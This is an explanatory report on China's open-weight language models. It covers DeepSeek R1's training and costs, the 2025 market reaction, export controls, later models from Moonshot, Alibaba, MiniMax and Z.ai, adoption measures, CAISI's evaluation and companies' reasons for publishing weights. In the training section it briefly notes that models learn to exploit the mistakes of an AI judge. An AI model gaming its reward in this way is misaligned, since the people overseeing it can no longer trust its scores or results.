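# China's open-weight AI models and the "DeepSeek moment"

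## What happened when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025?

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a large language model. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. On several mathematics and programming tests, it roughly matched o1, a reasoning model then sold by the American company OpenAI. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 for free. A week later, American technology shares fell sharply, and "the DeepSeek moment" became a common name for the time when investors and politicians outside China noticed how good Chinese AI had become.

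A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private. Customers use these closed models through an app or an API, which is paid access to a model running on someone else's servers. The company can raise the price, turn a customer away or retire the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so a downloaded copy keeps working whatever the developer later decides.

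Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), describes openness as a gradient and notes that many in the field call a model open-source only if its makers also share the training data and code. Few developers do. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a long account of its method but kept the training data, so R1 is open-weight.

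DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short and very permissive software licence. Anyone may use, modify, redistribute or sell the material, provided that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use. According to *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026), a retrospective by Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open models, the change led firms that had relied on closed models to begin putting R1 straight into their products.

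DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng ran the fund before he founded DeepSeek, and it provided all of DeepSeek's funding. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a July 2024 interview with Liang, reports that High-Flyer was last valued at $8 billion and had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, more than any other Chinese firm outside the technology giants. In May 2024 DeepSeek had already started a price war in China with a model that cost about one-seventieth as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Specialists knew the company well, but most investors had never heard of it.

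### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a model with no special training in reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company trained V3-Base to predict text using 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the computation required is closer to that of a much smaller model. This design is called a mixture of experts. Many of the model's layers contain a large set of small sub-networks, the experts, and a scoring rule activates only the few that best fit each token. DeepSeek refined an existing design. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), by an analyst at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, notes that Google had used it for translation in 2020 and the French company Mistral for a chatbot model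 in January 2024.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. They skipped the usual first step of showing the model worked solutions written by people, because they hypothesized that human solutions would limit what it could find. Instead, they gave it problems whose answers a computer can check. A program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, and ran code against a set of tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but not for reasoning in any particular way.

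The team turned these rewards into training with a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same question several times, and the method scores each answer against the others in the group:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

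Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the model gives four answers: 408, 398, 408 and 418. The right answer is 408, so the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0. (If all four answers follow the required format, the format reward cancels out.) The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the two chains of reasoning that ended in 408 more probable and the other two less probable. If only one of the four answers were right, its advantage would be about +1.7 and that of each wrong answer about −0.6, so a rare success counts for more. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question in that round. Two other terms in the formula keep any single update from changing the model too much.

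The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs another network, usually of similar size, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO does without this network. The change mainly saves computing resources, since PPO came close to GRPO on a mathematics test when Guo and colleagues tuned it carefully on a smaller model.

To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps. It measured progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The model solved 15.6% of the problems on the first attempt before this training and 77.9% afterwards. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's chains of reasoning also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent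 as it went back over its own steps.

DeepSeek's researchers presented this as reasoning that emerged without human teaching. That is true of the reinforcement learning, but they acknowledge that the base model, V3-Base, had already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and on some web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen good attempts because V3-Base already produced some. The method also depends on a reliable way to check answers. The team left mathematical proofs out of the training because a program could not easily mark them, and avoided using a second AI model to judge reasoning because models learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

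R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. To make a usable product, the team added four training stages. They first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning again with a bonus for keeping to one language. Third, they trained on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems, for which the team had kept only correct answers. The last stage was more reinforcement learning, in which reward models also scored answers for helpfulness and safety.

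| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| After the readable examples | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% |

So the long pipeline added two points in mathematics over R1-Zero. What it mostly bought was a model that did as its users asked.

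The team then used the same 800,000 examples for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They took six small open-weight models, from the Qwen family of the Chinese company Alibaba and the Llama family of the American company Meta, and trained them to imitate R1. The 32-billion-weight version scored 72.6% on the AIME. When the researchers instead put a Qwen model of that size through reinforcement learning of its own, it reached only 47.0%. For a small model, copying a strong teacher worked far better than practising alone. Anyone with modest hardware could now run a fairly good reasoning model, and anyone with a little more could make one. (OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had itself learned from OpenAI's outputs in this way, which DeepSeek denied.)

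R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1, and this was the comparison that was most widely repeated. On other tests, o1 had a clearer lead. On the 2025 AIME, which appeared after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. On short factual questions, R1 got 30% right and o1 got 47%. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek acknowledged that it was not much better than V3 at software engineering. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024 and announced a stronger successor, o3, in December. R1 had quickly matched a four-month-old product on some tests, but it had not caught up with the most capable models of the day. By December 2025, 21 newer open-weight models ranked above the original R1 in the user-voted ranking that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce.

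### What it cost

Much of the alarm came from a price. Newspapers and investors repeated that DeepSeek had built its model for under $6 million, while American companies were spending billions. The number has a plain origin in the V3 report, which predates R1. The final training of V3 took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour and multiplied:

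2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The report says this sum excludes the cost of earlier research and of trial runs on designs, methods and data. Because the sum counts only chip time, it also leaves out salaries and the price of owning the chips. The final run used a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst cited by ChinaTalk, guessed that DeepSeek had access to 50,000 chips of that generation, about 24 times as many, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

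The figure also did not cover R1. The cost of the reasoning stage became public only in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. That stage took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rental rate, which brought the two final runs to about $5.9 million in rented computing. Some coverage then repeated the earlier mistake on a smaller scale. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* has a subheading about a model made for $300,000, though the article explains that this was on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

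That is cheap, but the fair comparison is with another company's final run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If "a few" means three, DeepSeek's runs cost about a fifth as much, for a model that came out months later. The thousand-to-one ratio that frightened investors came from comparing the cost of DeepSeek's final run with another company's whole budget.

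### The market, the politicians and Amodei's reply

Alarm about R1 grew over a week. DeepSeek's free app climbed the download charts, and by Monday 27 January it had passed ChatGPT in Apple's store. On the Sunday, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that set off the space race. Investors sold shares on the Monday, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost just under 17% of its value, or $593 billion. That was the largest one-day loss of any company on Wall Street, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Oracle, a main investor in Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project announced days earlier, also fell (Fortune, 2025). President Trump said the same day that DeepSeek should be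 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Nvidia's shares fell because investors reasoned that if good models need fewer chips, the company would sell fewer. Two days later, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei called the fall baffling. He argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the same amount or more to train a better model, because a better model is worth so much.

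He also denied that DeepSeek had broken the trend in costs. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 appeared roughly a year after the American models it resembled, which accounts for a three- to fourfold reduction in cost. He judged it somewhat weaker than those models, which accounts for perhaps another factor of two. A model costing about one-eighth as much was therefore to be expected, though it was new for a Chinese company to get there first. R1 interested him less than V3 because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so young, and so little money had gone into it, that any company with a strong base model could catch up cheaply for a while.

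The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which is Amodei's guess. In 2020, his own team published a figure of 1.68-fold a year for better algorithms alone. At that rate, the same calculation gives a saving of a little over threefold, which makes V3 look ahead of the trend. His low opinion of R1 has also held up less well than the rest of his argument. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been influenced by R1 in some way.

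Amodei wrote mainly to defend American export controls, which bar Chinese buyers from the best AI chips. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had called for stricter controls weeks earlier. He argued that the controls had not failed, because they were designed to keep out the millions of chips he expected the most powerful systems to need, not a few tens of thousands. DeepSeek's H800s were legal to export until October 2023, and he took the reported mix of older, weaker and probably smuggled chips as a sign that the rules were working. He thought cheaper training made the controls more important, since each chip would now yield more.

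A commentary published the same day, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), drew the opposite lesson, arguing that Chinese engineers were learning to do more with less because chips were scarce, so the controls might be speeding China up. The V3 report gives this some support, since much of it describes ways to get more out of limited hardware. But efficiency also helps a company with plenty of chips, and Liang, DeepSeek's founder, had said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips, which suggests he didn't think the controls were helping. R1 alone could not settle the dispute, because both sides agreed that a talented team with tens of thousands of chips could build such a model. They disagreed about what would happen when frontier models needed far more chips.

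### The published recipe and the American turn to open models

R1's training method was probably the most lasting part of the release. OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning could produce a reasoning model, but it kept its method secret and hid the model's full chain of reasoning from users. DeepSeek published its method and let users see R1's full chain of reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company had "basically showed its hand", so that others could check and improve the method. Other laboratories did so, and Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, another reviewer, cited their attempts to replicate it as evidence that it works. By September 2025 users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model.

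American policy and business moved towards open weights within months. On 31 January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that his company had been on the wrong side of history on open weights. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan urged the government to encourage open-source and open-weight models, arguing that they could become global standards and that the United States should supply them. On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. DeepSeek was only one cause of the shift, since Meta had been giving away its Llama models for two years, but it changed the debate in Washington. Open release had often been seen there as helping China, and now it looked like an area where America was falling behind.

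In November 2025, the American start-up Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1, which it presented as the leading open-weight model from the United States. But Hugging Face notes that the model was a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3.

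## Who makes China's open-weight models, and how good and widely used are they?

By early December 2026, at least half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were publishing the weights of large models. The highest-ranked model, a position DeepSeek's once held, came from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that sells its models under the name Kimi.

| Maker | Recent model | Total weights | Weights published |
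|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | April 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | by July 2026 |
| MiniMax | M3.1 Flash | 428 billion | 23 October 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | early November 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 57 billion | 4 December 2026 |
| MiniMax | M4 | 2.74 trillion | promised, not yet out |

Moonshot builds the largest of these models. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights, a 1.56-terabyte download, on 27 July. Holding them in memory takes about a dozen of Nvidia's H200 chips, so far more people can download K3 than can run it. K3.1 Pro, announced in October, is K3 after much more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produced R1. It has the same number of weights as K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it uses about 104 billion of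 them at a time. The extra training helped much more on some tasks than on others. In independent tests reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), K3 scored 13% and K3.1 Pro 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests multi-step work at a computer's command line. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, the score rose only from 47% to 52%.

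DeepSeek's models have stayed cheap. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, put the average cost of one task from its index at $0.04 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.94 for K3. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September and an improved version in October.

Alibaba's Qwen family stands out for its range of sizes, and developers reuse the models as parts of other systems. The newest open one, Qwen4-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model with 256 experts. It sends each token through eight of them plus one that is always on, which makes about 3.8 billion weights active, few enough for a good home computer.

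Z.ai and MiniMax are start-ups that announced plans to list on the stock market around the end of 2025. Z.ai has moved quickly from GLM-5.2 to 5.3 and 5.4. On 3 December 2026, MiniMax launched M4, which it designed to run well on Chinese chips such as Huawei's. MiniMax used 20% as much compute for M4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training. The reasoning stage of DeepSeek's R1 had taken about 5% as many chip-hours as the training of V3, so the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek published now accounts for a much larger share of training compute.

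Several bigger companies began releasing open models later. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Tencent first used DeepSeek's models in its own products and then began opening its own models for video and 3D, and how Baidu, after years of preferring closed models, opened its Ernie 4.5 series. Xiaomi, best known for phones, also started training models, and in April 2026 its MiMo V2.5 Pro tied for first place among open-weight models in Artificial Analysis' ranking. ByteDance has done very well in China without opening its main model. It has opened only selected pieces, and its Doubao app passed 100 million daily users in December 2025.

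### Licences, and models held back

After R1, the permissive Apache 2.0 licence became nearly the default for Chinese open models, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). Alibaba chose it for the new Qwen4 model, while DeepSeek still releases mainly under the similarly permissive MIT licence.

Moonshot, by contrast, has made its licences more restrictive. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the MIT text with one added paragraph, which Willison (2026) quotes. A company whose product had more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to "prominently display 'Kimi K2'" in it. Under K3's licence, a large business that sells access to the model must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The newsletter Interconnected puts the threshold at $20 million in revenue a year and notes that almost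 every cloud company reselling models is above it. A hospital or university can run K3 on its own machines without such an agreement.

Customers of those hosts may get less freedom than they would expect from an open model. The American data company Databricks offers Kimi models as its own service, under terms that classify them as proprietary and forbid customers from using their output to build or train a competing system.

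Some of the best models are not open, or not open yet. Alibaba released its largest Qwen 4 model, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026, but customers can reach it only through Alibaba's API (Faisal, 2026, *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B*). The company has no fixed rule against opening large models, since in July it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion of them. MiniMax says it will release M4's weights after internal and outside safety tests. Moonshot took 11 days to publish K3's weights.

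On 3 December DeepSeek set conditions on its future releases. It will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, with stricter requirements for more capable models. DeepSeek may publish a model that falls below the strongest open-weight one. A model that matches or beats it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. If a model reaches the world frontier in any of the four risk areas, DeepSeek will withhold the weights unless it has documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

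### Two websites and three measures of use

Developers mostly find these models on Hugging Face, which is based in New York, and on ModelScope, its closest Chinese counterpart. Alibaba launched ModelScope in November 2022 with the China Computer Federation, a professional society. Like Hugging Face, it hosts models and datasets from many organisations, along with the software to run them. The main difference is that ModelScope's owner, Alibaba, also makes one of the leading model families and rents out the cloud computers on which people run them. Hugging Face describes Alibaba's models, chips, platforms and applications as a single engineering stack. Alibaba also publishes models on Hugging Face, and released the new Qwen4 model on both sites on the same day.

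*China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites Hugging Face data showing that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year, more than any other country's. This is the most quoted adoption figure, but downloads are a poor count of users. An automated system may fetch the same file every time it starts, while a bank may download a model once and serve it to thousands of staff. Each download also counts the same whether the model is small or large. The Hugging Face count leaves out ModelScope, so it probably understates use inside China. The 41% is decent evidence of which models developers outside China try, but not of how much the models are used.

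A second measure is the number of derivatives, the models that people make by further training or modifying published weights. By mid-2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 113,000 built on Qwen, against 27,000 on Meta's Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek. Derivatives are better evidence of commitment because somebody had to do something with the weights, though sometimes very little, since a compressed copy can count. The Qwen model with the most derivatives is one of the smallest, with half a billion weights. Alibaba's lead shows that Qwen is convenient to build on, but not that its models are the most capable.

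The third figure measures use directly. It comes from OpenRouter, an American marketplace through which developers can send requests to hundreds of competing models. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), from the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, says that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026 and had led the site for 29 weeks running. The figure covers all Chinese models, including any that are not open-weight. In July, independent reporting in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* also put Chinese models ahead, with open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai taking all of OpenRouter's top five places.

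But OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices and switch easily. Its figures leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Counting tokens also favours wordy models, because a model that uses twice as many tokens for the same job counts double. According to the same People's Daily article, token use inside China had passed 500 trillion a day, or 3,500 trillion a week. The total traffic of Chinese models on OpenRouter is about 3% of that.

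Named users are in some ways more informative than these totals. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built its model for Southeast Asian languages, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, on Qwen. Databricks sells access to Kimi. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, mention Nvidia's Nemotron models as an example of training on DeepSeek's outputs, a use that download counts would not capture.

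### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4

The most careful public estimate of the gap in ability comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded on 1 May that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had kept two of them private or obtained them from a restricted set, so developers could not easily have trained on their questions.

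To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. The method gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI scaled the scores so that every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, Opus has odds of about three to one, or 75%, and GPT-5.5 has odds of about 12.5 to one, or 93%. To convert the gap from points into months, CAISI plotted the best American and Chinese models by release date and compared the two lines. V4 scored about as well as GPT-5, which was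 then eight months old.

DeepSeek had rated V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old, in its own report. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics contest) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
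| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 is close to Opus or ahead of it in the first four rows but far behind in the last three, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report. V4 may have been trained on material resembling the well-known tests, or DeepSeek, like any company, may have tuned its model for the tests on which buyers would judge it. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, but either would make V4 look better on familiar tests than on new work.

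There are fair objections to the eight-month figure. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, and it built both PortBench and the hacking test itself. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and V4's hacking score is partly an estimate because CAISI ran only some of the exercises. CAISI ran the agent tasks with one generic program and a fixed token budget, and a model may do better with software designed for it. CAISI also combined five areas into a single scale with equal weight, so a model that is level in science and far behind in hacking gets a middling score that fits neither area, and someone asking it science questions would hardly notice the gap.

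These objections weaken the precision of the figure more than its direction.

CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. Scores on the ARC puzzles, which an independent foundation wrote, show the same kind of gap as scores on CAISI's own tests.

CAISI found only one American model of similar ability and price to V4, GPT-5.4 mini, and compared the cost of running each on tasks that both had solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. That is a real but moderate saving, far smaller than the fifty-fold differences that appear when people compare a cheap Chinese model with the most expensive American one, which is also much stronger.

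### Kimi K3.1 Pro against the best closed models

The gap between K3.1 Pro and the leading model grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index. On the version in use when it launched, K3.1 Pro scored 55, which made it the best open-weight model and fourth in the world. A few days later, on 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that version with one in which 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or hidden answers. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new version, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, the best models whose weights were already public, each scored 32.

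The firm had also added harder practical tasks in coding and science, so secrecy alone may not explain the change. Moonshot's own figures point to a weakness in science. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests models on research tasks, it reported 38.1% for K3.1 Pro, 63.3% for Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. On the ordinary Terminal-Bench, K3.1 Pro was level with Opus and ahead of Astra.

American companies then released stronger models. By 5 December, K3.1 Pro and MiniMax's M4 were tied at 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, according to *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). Artificial Analysis had by then scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so the best Chinese models were more than 15 points behind the leader. Index points don't convert neatly into months, so this gap can't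 be compared directly with CAISI's figure of eight months.

The price advantage has also narrowed at the top. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores 57. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, shows that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models for which no rival offered a higher score at a lower cost per task. M4, released since then, costs $1.74 per task, less than half of K3.1 Pro's $3.68. On these averages, a customer content to use an API had little reason in late November to pick K3.1 Pro over Sol. The stronger reason to choose K3.1 Pro is that its weights can be downloaded, unlike Sol's.

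## Why do Chinese companies release their models, and why does the state encourage it?

Training a large model takes months and a great deal of money, and a developer that publishes the weights lets every rival with enough chips sell the same product. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has explained why a company would do this. He gave two long interviews to the Chinese business publication Waves, and what appears to be a transcript of his meeting with investors leaked in July 2026.

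### Liang's argument

DeepSeek aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Lily Yu 于丽丽, 2023), the first of the interviews, Liang said the company would share most of its training results. He wanted even the maker of a small app to have cheap access to large models, and didn't want a few companies to monopolise the technology. He said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for basic research because the return on it is so low. He compared his fund's thousands of chips to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play it.

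By July 2024, in the interview that ChinaTalk translated, he had a fuller case:

1. Secrecy gives only a temporary lead. OpenAI keeps its methods to itself, and others still catch up.
2. The lasting advantage is a team that keeps learning and knows how to innovate.
3. Publishing costs such a team nothing, and researchers enjoy seeing others follow their work.
4. Chinese companies have lived off other people's research for 30 years and should start to contribute.

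He concluded that DeepSeek should publish. When the interviewer asked whether it would later close its models, as OpenAI and Mistral had, he said it would not.

He gave Nvidia as an example of an advantage that doesn't rest on secrets. In theory anyone could copy its chips, he said, but a rival would have to build a team from nothing and then catch up with the next generation. He also attributed Nvidia's lead to a whole community of Western engineers and companies who could see new technology coming, while Chinese chip designers got their information second-hand. He wanted a similar community in China, where other firms would build products on DeepSeek's models and DeepSeek would concentrate on research.

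Liang called open source more a cultural act than a commercial one. It earns a company respect, which he thought had a "cultural attraction." This gives the company, rather than the state, a kind of soft power. Engineers think well of DeepSeek because it gave them something useful, and some may want to work there. A government that promotes its country's models wants other governments to adopt its standards and take its side, which is much harder to achieve.

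The leaked document covers a four-hour online meeting about DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which closed in May 2026. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, published parts of it in English and warned that the transcript is unofficial and that Liang has not confirmed it. If it is genuine, he still puts research before products. He next wants to solve continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its training ends, but he admitted that nobody has found a method that works. He also said that DeepSeek now wants each model to be useful to the company's own researchers first, because a model that speeds up their work brings the next one sooner. He thought this might make progress non-linear.

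ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leak, observes that the dangers of AGI never came up during the four-hour pitch to investors. A pitch is not the most likely place to discuss them, and DeepSeek did publish a risk policy in December. But the omission is still striking, because Liang was describing AI that accelerates its own development.

### Does openness lead to AGI?

Liang's reasons do not show that publishing will get DeepSeek to AGI any sooner. A team that keeps learning is just as useful to a secretive company. Wanting China to contribute is a reason to share, whether or not sharing helps the research. His Nvidia example even supports secrecy, because if copying takes years when there are no secrets, a company that keeps secrets may hold its lead even longer. A temporary lead can also be valuable. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 is eight months behind the American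 frontier, which is long enough to sell a better product to many customers.

His 2024 remarks are also in tension with what he reportedly told investors. He could call a lead temporary as long as rivals always caught up. But if each model helps build its successor, the leading company may pull further ahead, and a few months of secrecy become much more valuable.

A better argument for openness is that outside developers improve a published model and publish their improvements, which DeepSeek can then use for free. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, cites two Chinese scholars, Wang Zhe and Xue Lan, who argue that open models let developers explore more technical paths and share the cost. That seems right, but OpenAI and Google can read the same publications and have more chips to put them to use, so sharing may speed up the whole field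 without helping DeepSeek catch up.

Liang's case makes more sense for a company that is behind and short of chips. Such a company gives away little by publishing its weights, because the leader already has something better. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that in the leaked transcript, Liang put China's computing power at 5% of America's and the resulting lag at two years. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds that a company with few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, other companies can do some of the serving. Liang also told investors that model companies would never take most of the profit from AI, because too many of them compete and only time and cost separate them. If he is right, a company that publishes its weights gives up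 little income.

If this view is right, companies should become more cautious about openness as their models near the frontier. DeepSeek's release conditions of December 2026 fit this prediction, since they become stricter once a model matches the strongest open-weight one. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the document setting out these conditions also reaffirmed the company's commitment to open weights, but that DeepSeek will now approve a model separately for its own online service and for download. This is a clear retreat from its unqualified promise of 2024, but DeepSeek gives safety as the reason, so it is only weak evidence about the company's commercial motives.

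### How free weights earn money

DeepSeek's main income comes from businesses that pay for its API. In February 2025 it published an analysis of what a day of serving V3 and R1 cost. The work took about 1,800 H800 chips, which would cost $87,072 a day to rent at $2 an hour each. Had DeepSeek charged R1's price for every token, it would have taken in $562,027:

(562,027 − 87,072) ÷ 87,072 = 5.45, or 545%

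This is profit as a percentage of cost; as a share of income, the usual way to state a margin, it is about 85%. ChinaTalk treats the $562,027 as R1's actual income, but DeepSeek presented it as theoretical and said its real income was much lower, because the website and app were free, V3 was cheaper than R1, and API customers got a discount at night. The calculation is good evidence that DeepSeek could run its models for far less than it charged, but it doesn't show that the company made a profit, since it leaves out research, training and salaries. Even the theoretical income would come to only about $205 million a year. For 2026, Liang reportedly spoke of a few hundred million dollars from business customers.

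Under the MIT licence, DeepSeek earns nothing when a bank runs its model in-house or a cloud company sells access to it. Moonshot's terms for large resellers of K3 are one way to address this. Alibaba followed with Qwen3.8, and Webster reports that it also sought a share of the revenue outside hosts earn from the model.

Alibaba can also make money by renting out servers, since a developer who builds on Qwen may well rent them from Alibaba Cloud. But with so many servers, Alibaba can also run its models for customers itself, which gives it more reason than a start-up has to keep its best model closed. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of an argument inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release the weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. Since then, Alibaba has kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, opened up again with 3.8, and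 then held back Qwen4-Max.

Publicity is a large part of what start-ups gain from releasing their models. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, kept its flagship closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, its product director, told ChinaTalk that R1's success changed the minds of Zhipu's leaders, because it showed them that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn something from its API. "You need to expand the cake first", he said. He also thought that releasing models openly was a Chinese company's only way into the American market, because customers there would not accept its API.

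Fame also helps companies hire and attract investors. Luong cites MiniMax, which raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and whose shares doubled on the first day. It is impossible to tell from the share price how much of that was due to open weights, but the company had clearly become well known, and few foreigners would have heard of it without them.

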